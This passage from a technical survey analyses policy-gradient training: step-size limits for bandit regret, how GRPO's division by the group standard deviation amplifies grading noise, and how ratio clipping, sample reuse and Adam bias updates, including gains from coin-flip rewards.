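With a step of 0.05, the upper bound of 120 is less than half the Lai–Robbins benchmark of 276. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) explains a similar result for a continuous-time version of the algorithm. As α approaches Δ, the leading term of the regret approaches log T/(2Δ), or about 69 here. The Lai–Robbins benchmark does not apply because setting the step size requires knowing the gap.

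If the gap is unknown, Baudry and colleagues suggest a step size of √(log T/T) (0.0037 in the table). This limits the regret to order √(T log T) on every two-option problem with rewards in this range, which is close to the worst-case benchmark. On this problem, though, the guarantee is about nine times weaker than with a step size of 0.05.

### More than two options

With two options, the expected update always widens the lead of the better one. With more options, it can do the opposite. Let L be the policy's expected loss in the current round. If b is the best option and a is another, the expected change in the difference between their parameters is

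α [ π(a) Δ_a + (π(b) − π(a)) L ].

The second term is negative when a is more likely than b. An option gains whenever it is better than the policy's average, in proportion to its own probability. If many bad options pull the average down, a good option that happens to be more likely than the best one can gain faster than the best one does.

In his later analysis of the standard discrete-time algorithm, Lattimore shows how small the steps must be to prevent this. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, all options start with equal probability, and several options may tie for best. Write Δ_min and Δ_max for the smallest and largest gaps among the inferior options. If

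α ≤ Δ_min² / (120 Δ_max log(KT)),

then the regret is of order K log K log T / α. At the largest permitted step, this is K log K (log T)² Δ_max/Δ_min², up to a constant.

The proof first bounds the parameters. Their sum never changes, and with high probability none falls much below −log T, because an option's parameter hardly moves once that option has become very unlikely.

The step-size condition comes from the next part, which shows that the best option never falls far behind. While the difference between its parameter and that of option a stays above −Δ_min/(2Δ_max), the expected change in this difference in each round is at least απ(a)Δ_a/2, and its variance is at most 4α²π(a). If S is the sum of π(a) over the rounds, the total expected gain is at least αΔ_min S/2, while the random fluctuations are of order α√(S log T). The fluctuations can exceed the gain by at most about α log T/Δ_min,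 whatever S is. Keeping this excess below Δ_min/(2Δ_max) requires a step size of order Δ_min²/(Δ_max log T).

The rest of the proof converts growth in the parameters into a bound on regret. Suppose for simplicity that there is one best option, b. Its parameter rises by απ(b)L per round on average and cannot exceed about K log T. Since this parameter is never far below the others, π(b) is at least of order 1/K, so the total loss is at most of order K² log T/α. Lattimore replaces one factor of K with log K by using the increase in π(b) as the parameter rises.

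The theorem shows how regret scales, but its constants are too large for the bound to be useful in practice. With two options, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the condition limits α to about 0.00006, which makes K log K log T/α more than 300,000. Always choosing the worse option would give a regret of only 100,000.

The dependence on the square of the gap is not just an artefact of the proof. In the continuous-time paper, Lattimore constructs a problem with one best option, one that is worse by a small gap Δ₂, and many that are worse by 1. The rewards of the two good options have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the others have none. If the number of options is at least a constant times log(T/Δ₂) and α is above a constant times Δ₂², the regret is proportional to TΔ₂. (For simplicity, the theorem also assumes that α is at most of order 1/K.)

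Early in the run, the bad options keep the average reward low, so whichever good option is ahead gains faster. Lattimore approximates the difference between the two leading parameters by a normal distribution with mean 2Δ₂(e^(s/2) − 1) and variance α(e^s − 1), where α is the step size and s increases as the bad options lose probability. The mean and standard deviation both grow as e^(s/2), so their ratio settles near 2Δ₂/√α and does not keep improving with more data. If √α is much larger than Δ₂, the two good options are almost equally likely to win. For Δ₂ = 0.002, the ratio settles near 1 at a step size of only 0.000016. By the time the bad options have disappeared, the policy is nearly certain of one of the two good options and takes a very long time to change. Lattimore's discrete-time simulations show the same behaviour, and those with three options suggest that the construction does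 need many bad ones.

When all inferior options have the same gap, no runner-up can benefit in this way, and the expected change in the difference simplifies to αΔπ(b)(1 − π(b) + π(a)), which is always positive. This allows a much larger step size. Baudry and colleagues prove logarithmic regret in this case if αe^(2α) ≤ 2Δ/(K + 2). For ten options with a gap of 0.1, α can be up to 0.016, about 300 times the limit in Lattimore's theorem for a million rounds. They also show that the step size must shrink in proportion to 1/K. As Lattimore restates their result, if α is above 3 log 3/(K − 1), some problem with gaps of at least 0.5 has regret that grows at least as fast as T^(2/3). Lattimore's own condition has no such 1/K limit, but it makes the step size depend on the length of the run, while their lower bound holds for a fixed step size as T goes to infinity.

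### Is logarithmic regret proven?

Mei and colleagues claimed logarithmic regret for any number of options, provided the step size is constant and small enough. Their argument gave a shortfall of C/t after t steps, which adds up to C log T over T steps. Baudry and colleagues found a problem in the argument and repaired it for two options. Lattimore calls the problem small and expects the corrected argument to give regret that grows as a power of log T, so the C/t rate is also in doubt. His own theorem gives regret of (log T)² at the largest permitted step size.

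*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jia and Ouyang, 2026), a newer preprint, proves logarithmic regret with a constant step size and unequal gaps. The proof requires a single best option and, for rewards between 0 and 1, a step size of at most Δ_min/(2K). The regret bound contains a constant that grows exponentially with the number of options. For ten options with a gap of 0.1 and the largest permitted step, the constant is about 23 million, so the bound is below the trivial limit ΔT only after more than 200 million rounds.

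The result permits steps proportional to the gap, but it is compatible with Lattimore's lower bound because of this exponential constant. The lower bound requires the number of options to grow with log T, and an exponential function of log T is a power of T, so on such problems the constant can be as large as the regret in Lattimore's construction. If the preprint is correct, logarithmic regret is proven for a fixed number of options, but no proof gives a useful bound for many options with very different gaps.

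### How noise limits the step size

Most of these theorems assume a fixed reward range or a noise level of at most 1, which hides the role of the noise. Rescaling the rewards makes it visible. Dividing every reward by σ and multiplying the step size by σ leaves all updates unchanged. A learner with noise σ, gap Δ and step size α therefore behaves exactly like one with noise 1, gap Δ/σ and step size ασ. With two options and noise 1, the continuous-time analysis requires the step size to be below the gap. In the original units, that is ασ < Δ/σ, or

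α < Δ/σ².

If all options are equally noisy, the continuous-time theorem of Jia and Ouyang requires α < 2Δ_min/(Kσ²), which for two options is the same ratio, Δ/σ². Baudry and colleagues similarly note that if the second and all higher moments of the reward are at most s², their condition becomes αC < Δ/s², so less variable rewards allow larger steps. Getting the same benefit with a UCB method would require narrowing its confidence bounds.

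At a gap Δ of 0.1, doubling the noise level σ from 1 to 2 lowers the limit on the step size α from 0.1 to 0.025. The leading term of the regret, log T/(2α), is therefore at least σ² log T/(2Δ), and this lower bound rises from about 69 to 276. Regret grows with the noise variance, as in the Lai–Robbins benchmark. Averaging four independent ratings for each draw would restore the step-size limit to 0.1.

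Lattimore's discrete-time condition depends on the reward range instead. If errors widen the range from 1 to B and the trainer shifts the rewards to start at zero, the same rescaling divides the permitted step size by B².

He also suggests increasing the step size during the run, because the best option is most likely to fall behind at the start. Once it has a clear lead, larger steps would do less harm. However, the learner cannot observe this lead, because the best option is unknown.

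The gradient estimate is unbiased in every case in this section, including those with linear regret, so an unbiased gradient alone does not guarantee low regret. *Small steps no more* proves eventual convergence for any constant step size, but that does not guarantee low regret either. Jia and Ouyang point out that rare runs can still dominate the expected regret.

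## Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The proof that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged works only if the update is linear in the reward. The error then contributes a separate term, ε ∇ log π(y), which averages to zero. If the trainer first applies a nonlinear function h to the observed reward, the error no longer separates in this way. For small errors of variance σ²,

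E[h(r + ε)] ≈ h(r) + h″(r) σ²/2,

so noise lowers the average transformed reward where h curves downward and raises it where h curves upward. Different outputs can shift by different amounts, and the learner may then favour the wrong one. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is also nonlinear, because the divisor depends on every reward in the group.

### Capping, exponentiating and selecting

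In the two-choice example, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. If the trainer caps rewards at 1 and the grader adds or subtracts 0.5 at random, A receives 1 or 0.5. Its average falls to 0.75 while B's stays at 0, so the expected gradient shrinks by a quarter. If the grader instead marks B exactly but adds or subtracts 3 at random on A, A receives 1 or −2. Its average falls to −0.5, below B's, so the learner moves toward B.

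Exponentiating the reward tends to have the opposite effect. If every output has the same error distribution, noise multiplies each output's average e^R by the same factor, which does no harm. But if A's grades are exact and B's have errors of ±2, the average of e^R is 2.72 for A and 3.76 for B, so training again favors B.

A trainer might also draw several outputs and train only on the one with the highest grade. If two outputs are equally good and have errors of ±1, the higher grade has an error of +1 three times in four, so the selected output's error averages +0.5. Selection also favours outputs that are hard to grade. In a group with one exactly graded A and three B's with errors of ±2, at least one B receives a 2 in seven cases out of eight, and the trainer then discards the A. The more B's the trainer draws, the more often this happens.

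For rewards of 0 or 1, any function h of a single reward is linear, since h(R) = h(0) + (h(1) − h(0))R. Capping or exponentiating such rewards therefore cannot change the direction of the expected gradient. This does not hold for operations that combine several rewards, such as selection or GRPO's division.

### When all outputs are equally good

For each prompt, GRPO draws G outputs and computes the mean R̄ and standard deviation s of their rewards. The advantage of output i is

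A_i = (R_i − R̄) / s.

Subtracting the mean only rescales the expected gradient, as shown earlier. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, s, makes the mean squared advantage exactly 1 in every group whose rewards are not all equal, so multiplying all the rewards by ten or by a thousandth doesn't change the advantages.

Now suppose all the outputs have the same true reward. With exact grades, every R_i − R̄ is zero and the group contributes no update. With noisy grades, the advantages are the errors minus their mean, divided by the errors' standard deviation, so they are of order one whether the errors are large or tiny.

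The expected update is still zero if the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every output. By symmetry, all the advantages then have the same average, and they sum to zero. But the variance no longer shrinks with the noise. Let W be the mean squared score. The variance of the group's update is

W/G with the division, and σ² W (G − 1)/G² without it.

For eight outputs and errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by s makes the variance of the advantages about 11,000 times as large. Better grading does not reduce this variance, because averaging four ratings halves the standard deviation of normally distributed errors but leaves the distribution of the advantages unchanged. Implementations add a small constant to s to avoid dividing by zero, but in the recommender experiments of *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* the constant is 0.0001, which suppresses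 only errors of about that size or smaller.

Groups without true differences are common. If a prompt's success rate is p and the marks are right or wrong, all G outputs get the same mark with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Bay and Yearick apply this formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and find that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards such groups, which contribute nothing when the marks are exact. But if the rewards contain even slight continuous noise, no group has a standard deviation of exactly zero, so the filter removes none of them.

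### When outputs differ

In a large group, the divisor settles near a fixed value for each prompt. If the errors are independent, s² is close to Var(r) + σ², where Var(r) is the variance of the true reward among the outputs, and the expected update for the prompt is roughly

∇J / √(Var(r) + σ²).

The direction for each prompt is still right, but noise now affects how much each prompt counts. Suppose two prompts both resemble the two-choice example at θ = 0, where the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5. If one is graded exactly, its weight is 1/0.5 = 2. If the other is graded with errors of ±1, its weight is 1/√1.25 ≈ 0.89, less than half as much. If the prompts share parameters, as they do in a language model, the difference in weight changes the direction of the combined update.

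Giving less weight to noisy prompts can lower the variance. But the division also gives more weight to prompts whose outputs barely differ in true reward, where noise can make up most of the advantage. With an error standard deviation of 0.1, noise makes up about 4% of the mean squared advantage if the true rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, but 99% if they have a standard deviation of 0.01. The division gives both groups the same mean squared advantage.

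Dividing by the group's standard deviation reweights prompts even when the marks are exact. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong marks and large groups, the division multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on that prompt. A prompt that the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, while one that it solves half the time gets a weight of 2. On Big-Math, the division raises the very easy and very hard problems' share of the gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

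### Two outputs

With two outputs, one reward lies above the mean and the other below it, each by half their difference, which is also the standard deviation. The higher reward therefore always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower one −1, however large or small the difference is.

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the true difference is Δ, the better output's average advantage is 2Φ(Δ/(σ√2)) − 1, where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. For σ = 1, this gives:

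| True difference | Average advantage without division | With division, exact rewards | With division, noisy rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.056 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.97 |

Noise leaves the average advantage unchanged unless we divide by the group's standard deviation. With the division, noise reduces the average advantage from 1 to 0.52 for a true difference of 1, and almost to zero for a difference of 0.1. Noise also makes the average advantage depend partly on the size of the difference, whereas with exact rewards a difference of 0.1 gets the same advantage as a difference of 3.

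Noise of this kind cannot reverse the direction, because the difference between two independent errors from the same distribution is symmetric around zero. Skewed errors can reverse it if their distribution differs between responses. Suppose A's true reward is 0.1, with an error of +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise, and B's reward is always exactly 0. A's errors average zero, but its observed reward is −0.9 nine times in ten and 9.1 otherwise. Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1 and +1, so A's average advantage is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, even though A is better.

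If the policy chooses A and B with equal probability, half of all pairs contain one of each. The expected update is then −0.2 with the division and +0.0125 without it. With the division, the expected update is still negative in moderately larger groups, at −0.26 with eight outputs and slightly below zero with 64, because a rare error of +9 raises the divisor as well as A's reward. It becomes a small step toward A, of about +0.012, only in the limit of very large groups.

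### When the whole group shares one random outcome

A larger group makes the divisor steadier only if the errors within it are largely independent, and in forecasting they are not. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a language model to search the news and give probabilities for future events. The model makes several forecasts of the same event, and one outcome determines the reward for all of them. Each forecast's reward is its expected value plus an error that is caused by the outcome and averages to zero over the possible outcomes.

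The reward is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. (This "score" is unrelated to the gradient of the log-probability.) A forecaster minimises the expected Brier score by reporting the true probability. If an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the policy reports 0.8 or 0.9 equally often, the expected Brier score is 0.32 for a report of 0.8 and 0.34 for 0.9, so the learner should move toward 0.8.

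If the event happens, the penalty for reporting 0.9 is only 0.06 smaller than the other report's, but in a large group the division turns this into an advantage of about +1. If the event does not happen, the penalty for 0.9 is 0.34 larger, but its advantage is still only about −1. The event happens four times in five, so the overconfident report has an average advantage of about +0.6, and enlarging the group does not remove it.

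Ye and colleagues derive the general form, extending an analysis of yes-or-no events by Bereket and Leskovec (2025). Let q_k be the true probability of outcome k, and σ_k the standard deviation of the rewards across the policy's reports if k happens. In large groups, the division has the same effect as replacing each q_k with a probability proportional to q_k/σ_k. In the example, the learner is updated as if the event's probability were about 0.96. Other values of σ_k can flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes instead of causing overconfidence.

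The training runs agree with this analysis. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, with and without the division, using either the Brier score or a logarithmic score as the reward. They tested the saved models on 797 event-date pairs covering 230 events. The division made both scores progressively worse during training, including the one not used as the reward, while the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often. The damage was mostly to calibration, with forecasts that were too extreme. This is unusually specific support for the theory, because a general loss of learning would probably have reduced accuracy too.

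### Reward models, varied human answers and agents

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested the effect of the division when a reward model gives each response a continuous grade. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses to each. Removing the division from GRPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on the creative-writing part of ArenaHard from 61.1% to 68.1%. With an added reward for diversity, results were again mostly better without the division, but one variant's ArenaHard win rate fell from 69.7% to 68.8%. In mathematics, where an automatic check marked answers right or wrong, the division made little difference.

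Li and colleagues attribute the gains to amplifying noise less. That is plausible, but the ablation does not isolate this effect, because removing the division also changes how much weight each prompt gets. A reward model also normally gives the same response the same grade every time, so its errors are mostly fixed for each response. The division magnifies those errors too when the responses are close in quality.

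*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* rewards each list of recommended titles by comparing it with one randomly drawn responder's suggestions, which makes the reward noisy. On the film data, the choice of responder accounts for 85% of the variance of the advantages. Averaging the advantages over responders after dividing by the group's standard deviation removes this noise without changing the expected update, and it improved recall by 0.93 percentage points. Averaging the rewards before dividing also removes the noise, but it changes the expected update because the average of several ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

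Suppose one list contains a title that only one of 40 responders named, and the other lists contain no hits. The averaged rewards are 1/40 and 0, and dividing by the standard deviation stretches them to the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. One training run with averaged rewards and group scaling failed. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved from its starting point, rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally with the same reward once the experimenters controlled the length of its lists, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case. The paper recommends giving a title a reward of 1 if any responder named it. With eight lists and rewards of 0 or 1, the divisor can vary by a factor of only 1.51 between groups whose rewards are not all equal. This reward changes the objective, because a title with one vote counts as much as a title with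 40, but training reached the baseline's 2,000-step validation recall in 25% to 53% of the steps.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studies groups with little reward variance in agents that act over several turns. Assuming zero-mean noise, it proves that the magnitude of the expected gradient, without the division, is at most the standard deviation of the observed reward times the root mean squared score. The caption to its gradient measurements says that substantial gradients persist when reward variance is near zero, as they would with the division, but the main text says they nearly vanish. Because of this conflict, the measurements are weak evidence for setting a minimum variance.

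They also bound the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio from above by √G times the observed reward's standard deviation divided by the noise's standard deviation. Since the observed reward includes the noise, this bound is always at least √G, so it cannot show that noise dominates. Using the true reward's standard deviation instead gives a bound that approaches zero as the outputs become equally good.

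Wang and colleagues sorted the prompts for a box-pushing puzzle by reward variance and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter model on each quarter. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. They then trained on only the highest-variance prompts at each step. Averaged over four tasks, this filter improved GRPO by 3.7 percentage points and Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, by only 0.8. This difference fits the idea that the division makes low-variance groups harmful, but other causes must contribute, because the gain was largest, 6.9 points, for PPO, which does not divide by a group's standard deviation. Wang and colleagues emphasize the role of the penalties that keep the policy random and close to its starting point, which dominate when the reward gradient is weak.

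Filtering by observed variance does not distinguish true differences from noise. In a grid game with increasingly random movement, the filter helped up to 50% randomness, but its advantage disappeared at 80% to 100%. Selecting individual trajectories worked less well than selecting prompts. In a group with few true differences, the trajectories with the highest and lowest rewards are mostly those with the largest errors. Keeping only the best- and worst-rewarded trajectories for each prompt in the box-pushing puzzle gave a success rate of 16.8%, compared with 23.6% for the prompt filter and 12.9% for no filter.

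### Adding noise on purpose

In *ReDit*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) add fresh, zero-mean noise to discrete rewards, such as right-or-wrong scores, before GRPO computes the mean and standard deviation. They report that, on average, the method matches ordinary GRPO with about 10% of the training steps and performs 4% better after similar training. In their comparisons on 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the noisy version had higher test accuracy after 1,000 steps than ordinary GRPO reached in 9,000.

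Their main explanation is that greater reward variance speeds up learning. They cite a theorem by Razin and colleagues (2025) that the time needed for a given improvement is at least on the order of the reward variance to the power −1/3. But this variance comes from differences between the rewards of different outputs. Fresh noise makes the observed rewards more variable without changing any output's average reward, so it leaves the theorem's variance unchanged. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect added noise to speed up learning.

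Wei and colleagues also point out that noise produces a gradient when all the outputs get the same mark. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this gradient full-sized, but its average is zero. In their plots, ordinary GRPO's gradient length often falls below 0.01 and sometimes jumps above 5, while the noisy version's length is steadier. Random updates alone would prevent near-zero gradients, so the steadier length is not evidence of a better learning signal.

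The added noise also changes GRPO's expected update, contrary to their claim, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The change is small for mild noise. If one of eight answers is correct, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the typical divisor from 0.33 to about 0.35. With a standard deviation of 1, the divisor hardly depends on how many answers are correct, so the expected update becomes roughly proportional to that of Dr. GRPO. Dropping the division would have the same effect without the extra variance.

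The reported gains may still be real. Random updates could help a policy leave a bad region, as in the bandit experiments of Garg and colleagues, and ratio clipping can change the policy systematically even when the advantages favor no direction on average. Adding the same noise without the division would test whether the division is responsible for the gains. Mild noise would then cause only small updates in unanimous groups and leave the weights of the prompts unchanged, so if the gains remained, neither effect of the division could explain them.

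### When to divide and what to use instead

Division is most useful when the rewards are reliable and their scale differs arbitrarily between prompts. It also gives more weight to hard prompts. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 prompts and exact marks, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* used rewards of 0 or 1 from single responders. On its film data, dividing by each group's standard deviation gave better test recall than dividing by the whole batch's for six of seven models, with a largest difference of 1.2 percentage points. On books and music, dividing by the batch's standard deviation was slightly better in all three comparisons.

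For noisy continuous rewards, the simplest alternative is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The update is then linear in the rewards again, but prompts with a wider range of rewards have more influence, so the trainer has to put the rewards on a sensible common scale beforehand.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the overall size of the updates steady and gives every prompt in the batch the same divisor. A single group has little effect on this divisor, and in the recommender experiments, with 384 lists per batch, the remaining bias from one group is of order 1/384. Using a standard deviation from earlier batches removes this bias too, because the divisor is fixed before the grader marks the new outputs.

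A trainer can keep dividing within groups but add a larger constant to s, comparable to the standard deviation of the grading errors. If the constant and that standard deviation are both 0.1, errors in a group of equally good outputs produce advantages about half their usual size. Smaller errors produce smaller advantages, so better grading again reduces the variance. The division is still nonlinear, so skewed errors can still bias the update.

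## Clipping, reused samples and training on random rewards

Generating outputs takes a lot of compute, so trainers often take several gradient steps on each batch. The first is an ordinary policy-gradient step. After it, the policy differs from the one that produced the batch, and the usual way of handling this can make the average update nonzero even when the rewards are random.

### Ratio clipping

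Let π_old be the policy that generated the batch and π the current one. The ratio ρ(y) = π(y)/π_old(y) is 1 before the first step. Multiplying each advantage by this ratio corrects for the outdated sample, because outputs that the current policy would draw more often then count for more. To keep a few large ratios from dominating the update, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization, on which GRPO is based) and GRPO maximise

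min( ρ Â, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) Â ),

where Â is the advantage and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) moves any ratio outside the range to the nearer limit. Trainers can choose other limits, and for language models they usually apply the rule to each token.

The gradient of this expression is Â∇ρ, except that it is zero when the advantage is positive and the ratio is above 1.2, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is below 0.8. Clipping therefore has no effect on the first step, when every ratio is 1.

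*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the average gradient on later steps when a coin flip decides every reward. While the probability ratio ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages cancel on average. Above 1.2, only negative advantages still contribute, so the average gradient is −μ∇ρ, which lowers the output's probability. Below 0.8, only positive advantages contribute, so the average gradient is +μ∇ρ, which raises it. Here μ is half the average size of the advantage.

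Suppose the two-choice learner starts a batch with a probability of 0.85 for A and 0.15 for B, and both have the same expected reward. A's ratio would exceed 1.2 only at a probability of 1.02, which is impossible, and falls below 0.8 at 0.68. B's limits are much closer, at 0.12 and 0.18. After earlier steps have moved the policy, the average gradient from unused outputs in the batch is:

| Current π(A) | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Average gradient |
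|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.88 | Inside the limits | Below 0.8 | −μ π(A) π(B) |
| 0.82 to 0.88 | Inside the limits | Inside the limits | 0 |
| 0.68 to 0.82 | Inside the limits | Above 1.2 | +μ π(A) π(B) |
| Below 0.68 | Below 0.8 | Above 1.2 | +2μ π(A) π(B) |

Clipping pulls the policy back toward its starting point, but more strongly when A has become less likely. If the earlier steps moved θ up or down by 1 with equal probability, π(A) is now 0.94 or just under 0.68. With advantages of ±1, the average gradient is −0.029 at the higher probability and +0.219 at the lower one. The overall average is +0.095, so the learner tends to move toward A, the option that was more likely at the start. If the earlier steps moved θ by 0.3 instead of 1, the overall average is only +0.013.

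Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for random rewards in a simple setting, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it, as B's two limits do in the example.

### Using the same errors twice

The calculation above assumes that each output is used for only one step. Many trainers go through a batch several times, which causes a bias even without clipping. After the first step, the policy depends on the errors in that batch's rewards, which violates an assumption of the proof that zero-mean noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

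In this example, the same learner trains on a batch of one output, with a random advantage of ±1 and a step size of 0.3. The first update averages zero. The second step on the same output has four cases.

| Output and advantage | Chance | Ratio after first step | Gradient without clipping | Gradient with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1 | 42.5% | 1.007 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| A, −1 | 42.5% | 0.993 | −0.155 | −0.155 |
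| B, +1 | 7.5% | 1.237 | −1.007 | 0 |
| B, −1 | 7.5% | 0.802 | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Average | | | −0.027 | +0.049 |

Without clipping, the second step favours B on average. The first step has made a rewarded B likelier and a penalised B less likely, so the second step raises a rewarded B more than it lowers a penalised one. Clipping removes the second update for a rewarded B but keeps it for a penalised B, because a smaller step is enough to raise B's ratio to 1.2 than to lower it to 0.8. The average then favours A. With a step size of 1, both B cases exceed their limits and the average is −0.013, so the direction of the bias depends on the step size.

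In a batch of K outputs, each error moves the policy only about 1/K as far, so the bias from reusing that error shrinks as the batch grows. Splitting a batch into smaller parts and using each part once avoids this bias, because the errors in each part have not yet affected the policy. Clipping can still cause a bias because the earlier parts have moved the policy.

### Gradient-norm clipping and Adam

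Two other common operations change the gradient estimate after it is computed, and can bias an estimate that was unbiased. One is gradient-norm clipping, which shortens any estimate longer than a set maximum to that maximum. In the original two-choice example with errors of ±1, no baseline and equal probabilities, the four estimates are 1, 0, −0.5 and 0.5, with mean 0.25. A maximum length of 0.5 changes the 1 to 0.5 and halves the mean to 0.125.

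Limiting the length of each gradient estimate can also favour likely outputs when the rewards are random. Suppose π(A) = 0.9, and a coin flip pays 1 or 0 whichever option the learner draws. Without a baseline, a rewarded A gives an estimate of 0.1 and a rewarded B gives −0.9, and the average is zero. With a maximum length of 0.5, B's estimate becomes −0.5 and the average becomes +0.02, which favours A. A baseline of 0.5 removes this effect because the two coin results then give opposite estimates for each option, which still cancel on average after shortening.

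Adam, the usual optimiser for large neural networks, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). The step is the learning rate times m/√v, apart from a small constant in the denominator. If a parameter's gradient averages 0.25 with noise of standard deviation 0.25, its average step is about 0.71 times the learning rate. For another parameter with the same average gradient but ten times the noise, it is about 0.10 times the learning rate. The expected step therefore no longer points along the expected gradient, although each parameter still moves in the right direction on average. The common setting gives the newest squared gradient a weight of only 0.1% in v, so a single error barely changes the v that divides it, and noise mostly affects the relative sizes of the steps.

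Adam also makes the step size insensitive to the scale of the noise. If a parameter's gradient is pure noise and each new gradient makes up 10% of Adam's running average m, the typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. Training on random rewards with Adam can therefore move the parameters far from where they started, even if the gradients are very small.

### Gains from coin flips

Training on coin-flip rewards tests a method for such biases, because the expected gradient is exactly zero and an unbiased method should leave the parameters unchanged on average. The same holds for accuracy only when the parameter changes are small. In the two-choice case, suppose A is the correct answer and starts at a probability of 0.15. Moving θ up or down by 1 with equal probability gives 0.32 or 0.06, which averages 0.19. Undirected changes can therefore slightly raise the average accuracy of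 a model that starts low, and slightly reduce it for one that starts high.

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using GRPO with rewards of 1 or 0 chosen by a fair coin flip. After 300 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Setting the probability of a 1 to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 also led to large gains, while a reward that was always 0 changed nothing, as expected. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly stayed flat or got worse under random rewards.

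Qwen2.5-Math-7B was unusually easy to improve. Before random-reward training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a Python solution raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training. A small increase in what the model already did most often could therefore raise its score without teaching it any mathematics.

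In the original version, Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the source of this push but left the exact mechanism open. In the abstract of their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation. The main evidence is an ablation that removed clipping in three ways. One run switched it off in the code, another used the whole batch for each update, and a third shrank the batch to the size of a single update. Over 650 steps, only the run with clipping showed the rise in code and accuracy.

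The ablation is hard to interpret because using the whole batch for one update does more than remove clipping. The standard setup, with 64 prompts per batch, 16 responses to each and 128 responses per update, makes eight updates per batch. A single update averages the random rewards over eight times as many responses, so the policy should drift less at random even if clipping has no effect. Switching clipping off in the code avoids this confound, but Shao and colleagues found that runs without clipping differ greatly by random seed and can improve or decline by chance. Their *Spurious Rewards* slides report little or no improvement on average without clipping. That average is better evidence than any single curve, but estimating it precisely takes many runs.

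### A comparison of four methods

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four methods of training the same Qwen model on MATH problems with random rewards. Two of the methods, REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline and REBEL, follow the policy gradient closely. REBEL adjusts the policy so that the change in the relative log-probability of two responses matches the difference in their rewards. Both methods left performance flat with random rewards and improved it with correct ones. PPO and GRPO changed performance considerably with random rewards, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

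A random walk would produce movement in both directions, so those runs do not establish a consistent bias. The comparison does not isolate the effect of clipping either, because GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the random movements larger.

The bandit experiment is better evidence of bias. It had two options with the same expected reward, and GRPO favoured the one that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. This agrees with the clipping calculation above. Memorised answers cannot have caused this effect, but the experiment cannot show that the effect is large enough to explain a 21-point gain in a language model.

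### Does clipping supply a learning signal?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping does not explain the gains from random rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with the hyperparameters of Shao and colleagues, running several trials with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens. The disagreement with Shao and colleagues may be partly due to different software and prompts, and possibly to run-to-run variation. But the gains without clipping show that clipping is not necessary for a run to improve.

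Their theoretical argument is weaker. They calculate that the average absolute size of the unclipped term is at least 17 times that of the clipping correction, and conclude that the correction is not a meaningful signal. But with random rewards the unclipped term averages to zero, and the correction may not. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while the total of the unclipped term would grow only with the square root of that number. At a ratio of exactly 17, the two totals would be equal in size after 17² = 289 updates, and 300 batches of eight updates each make 2,400 updates. The true ratio could be much higher, and the correction's direction could vary, so this calculation doesn't show that clipping matters either.

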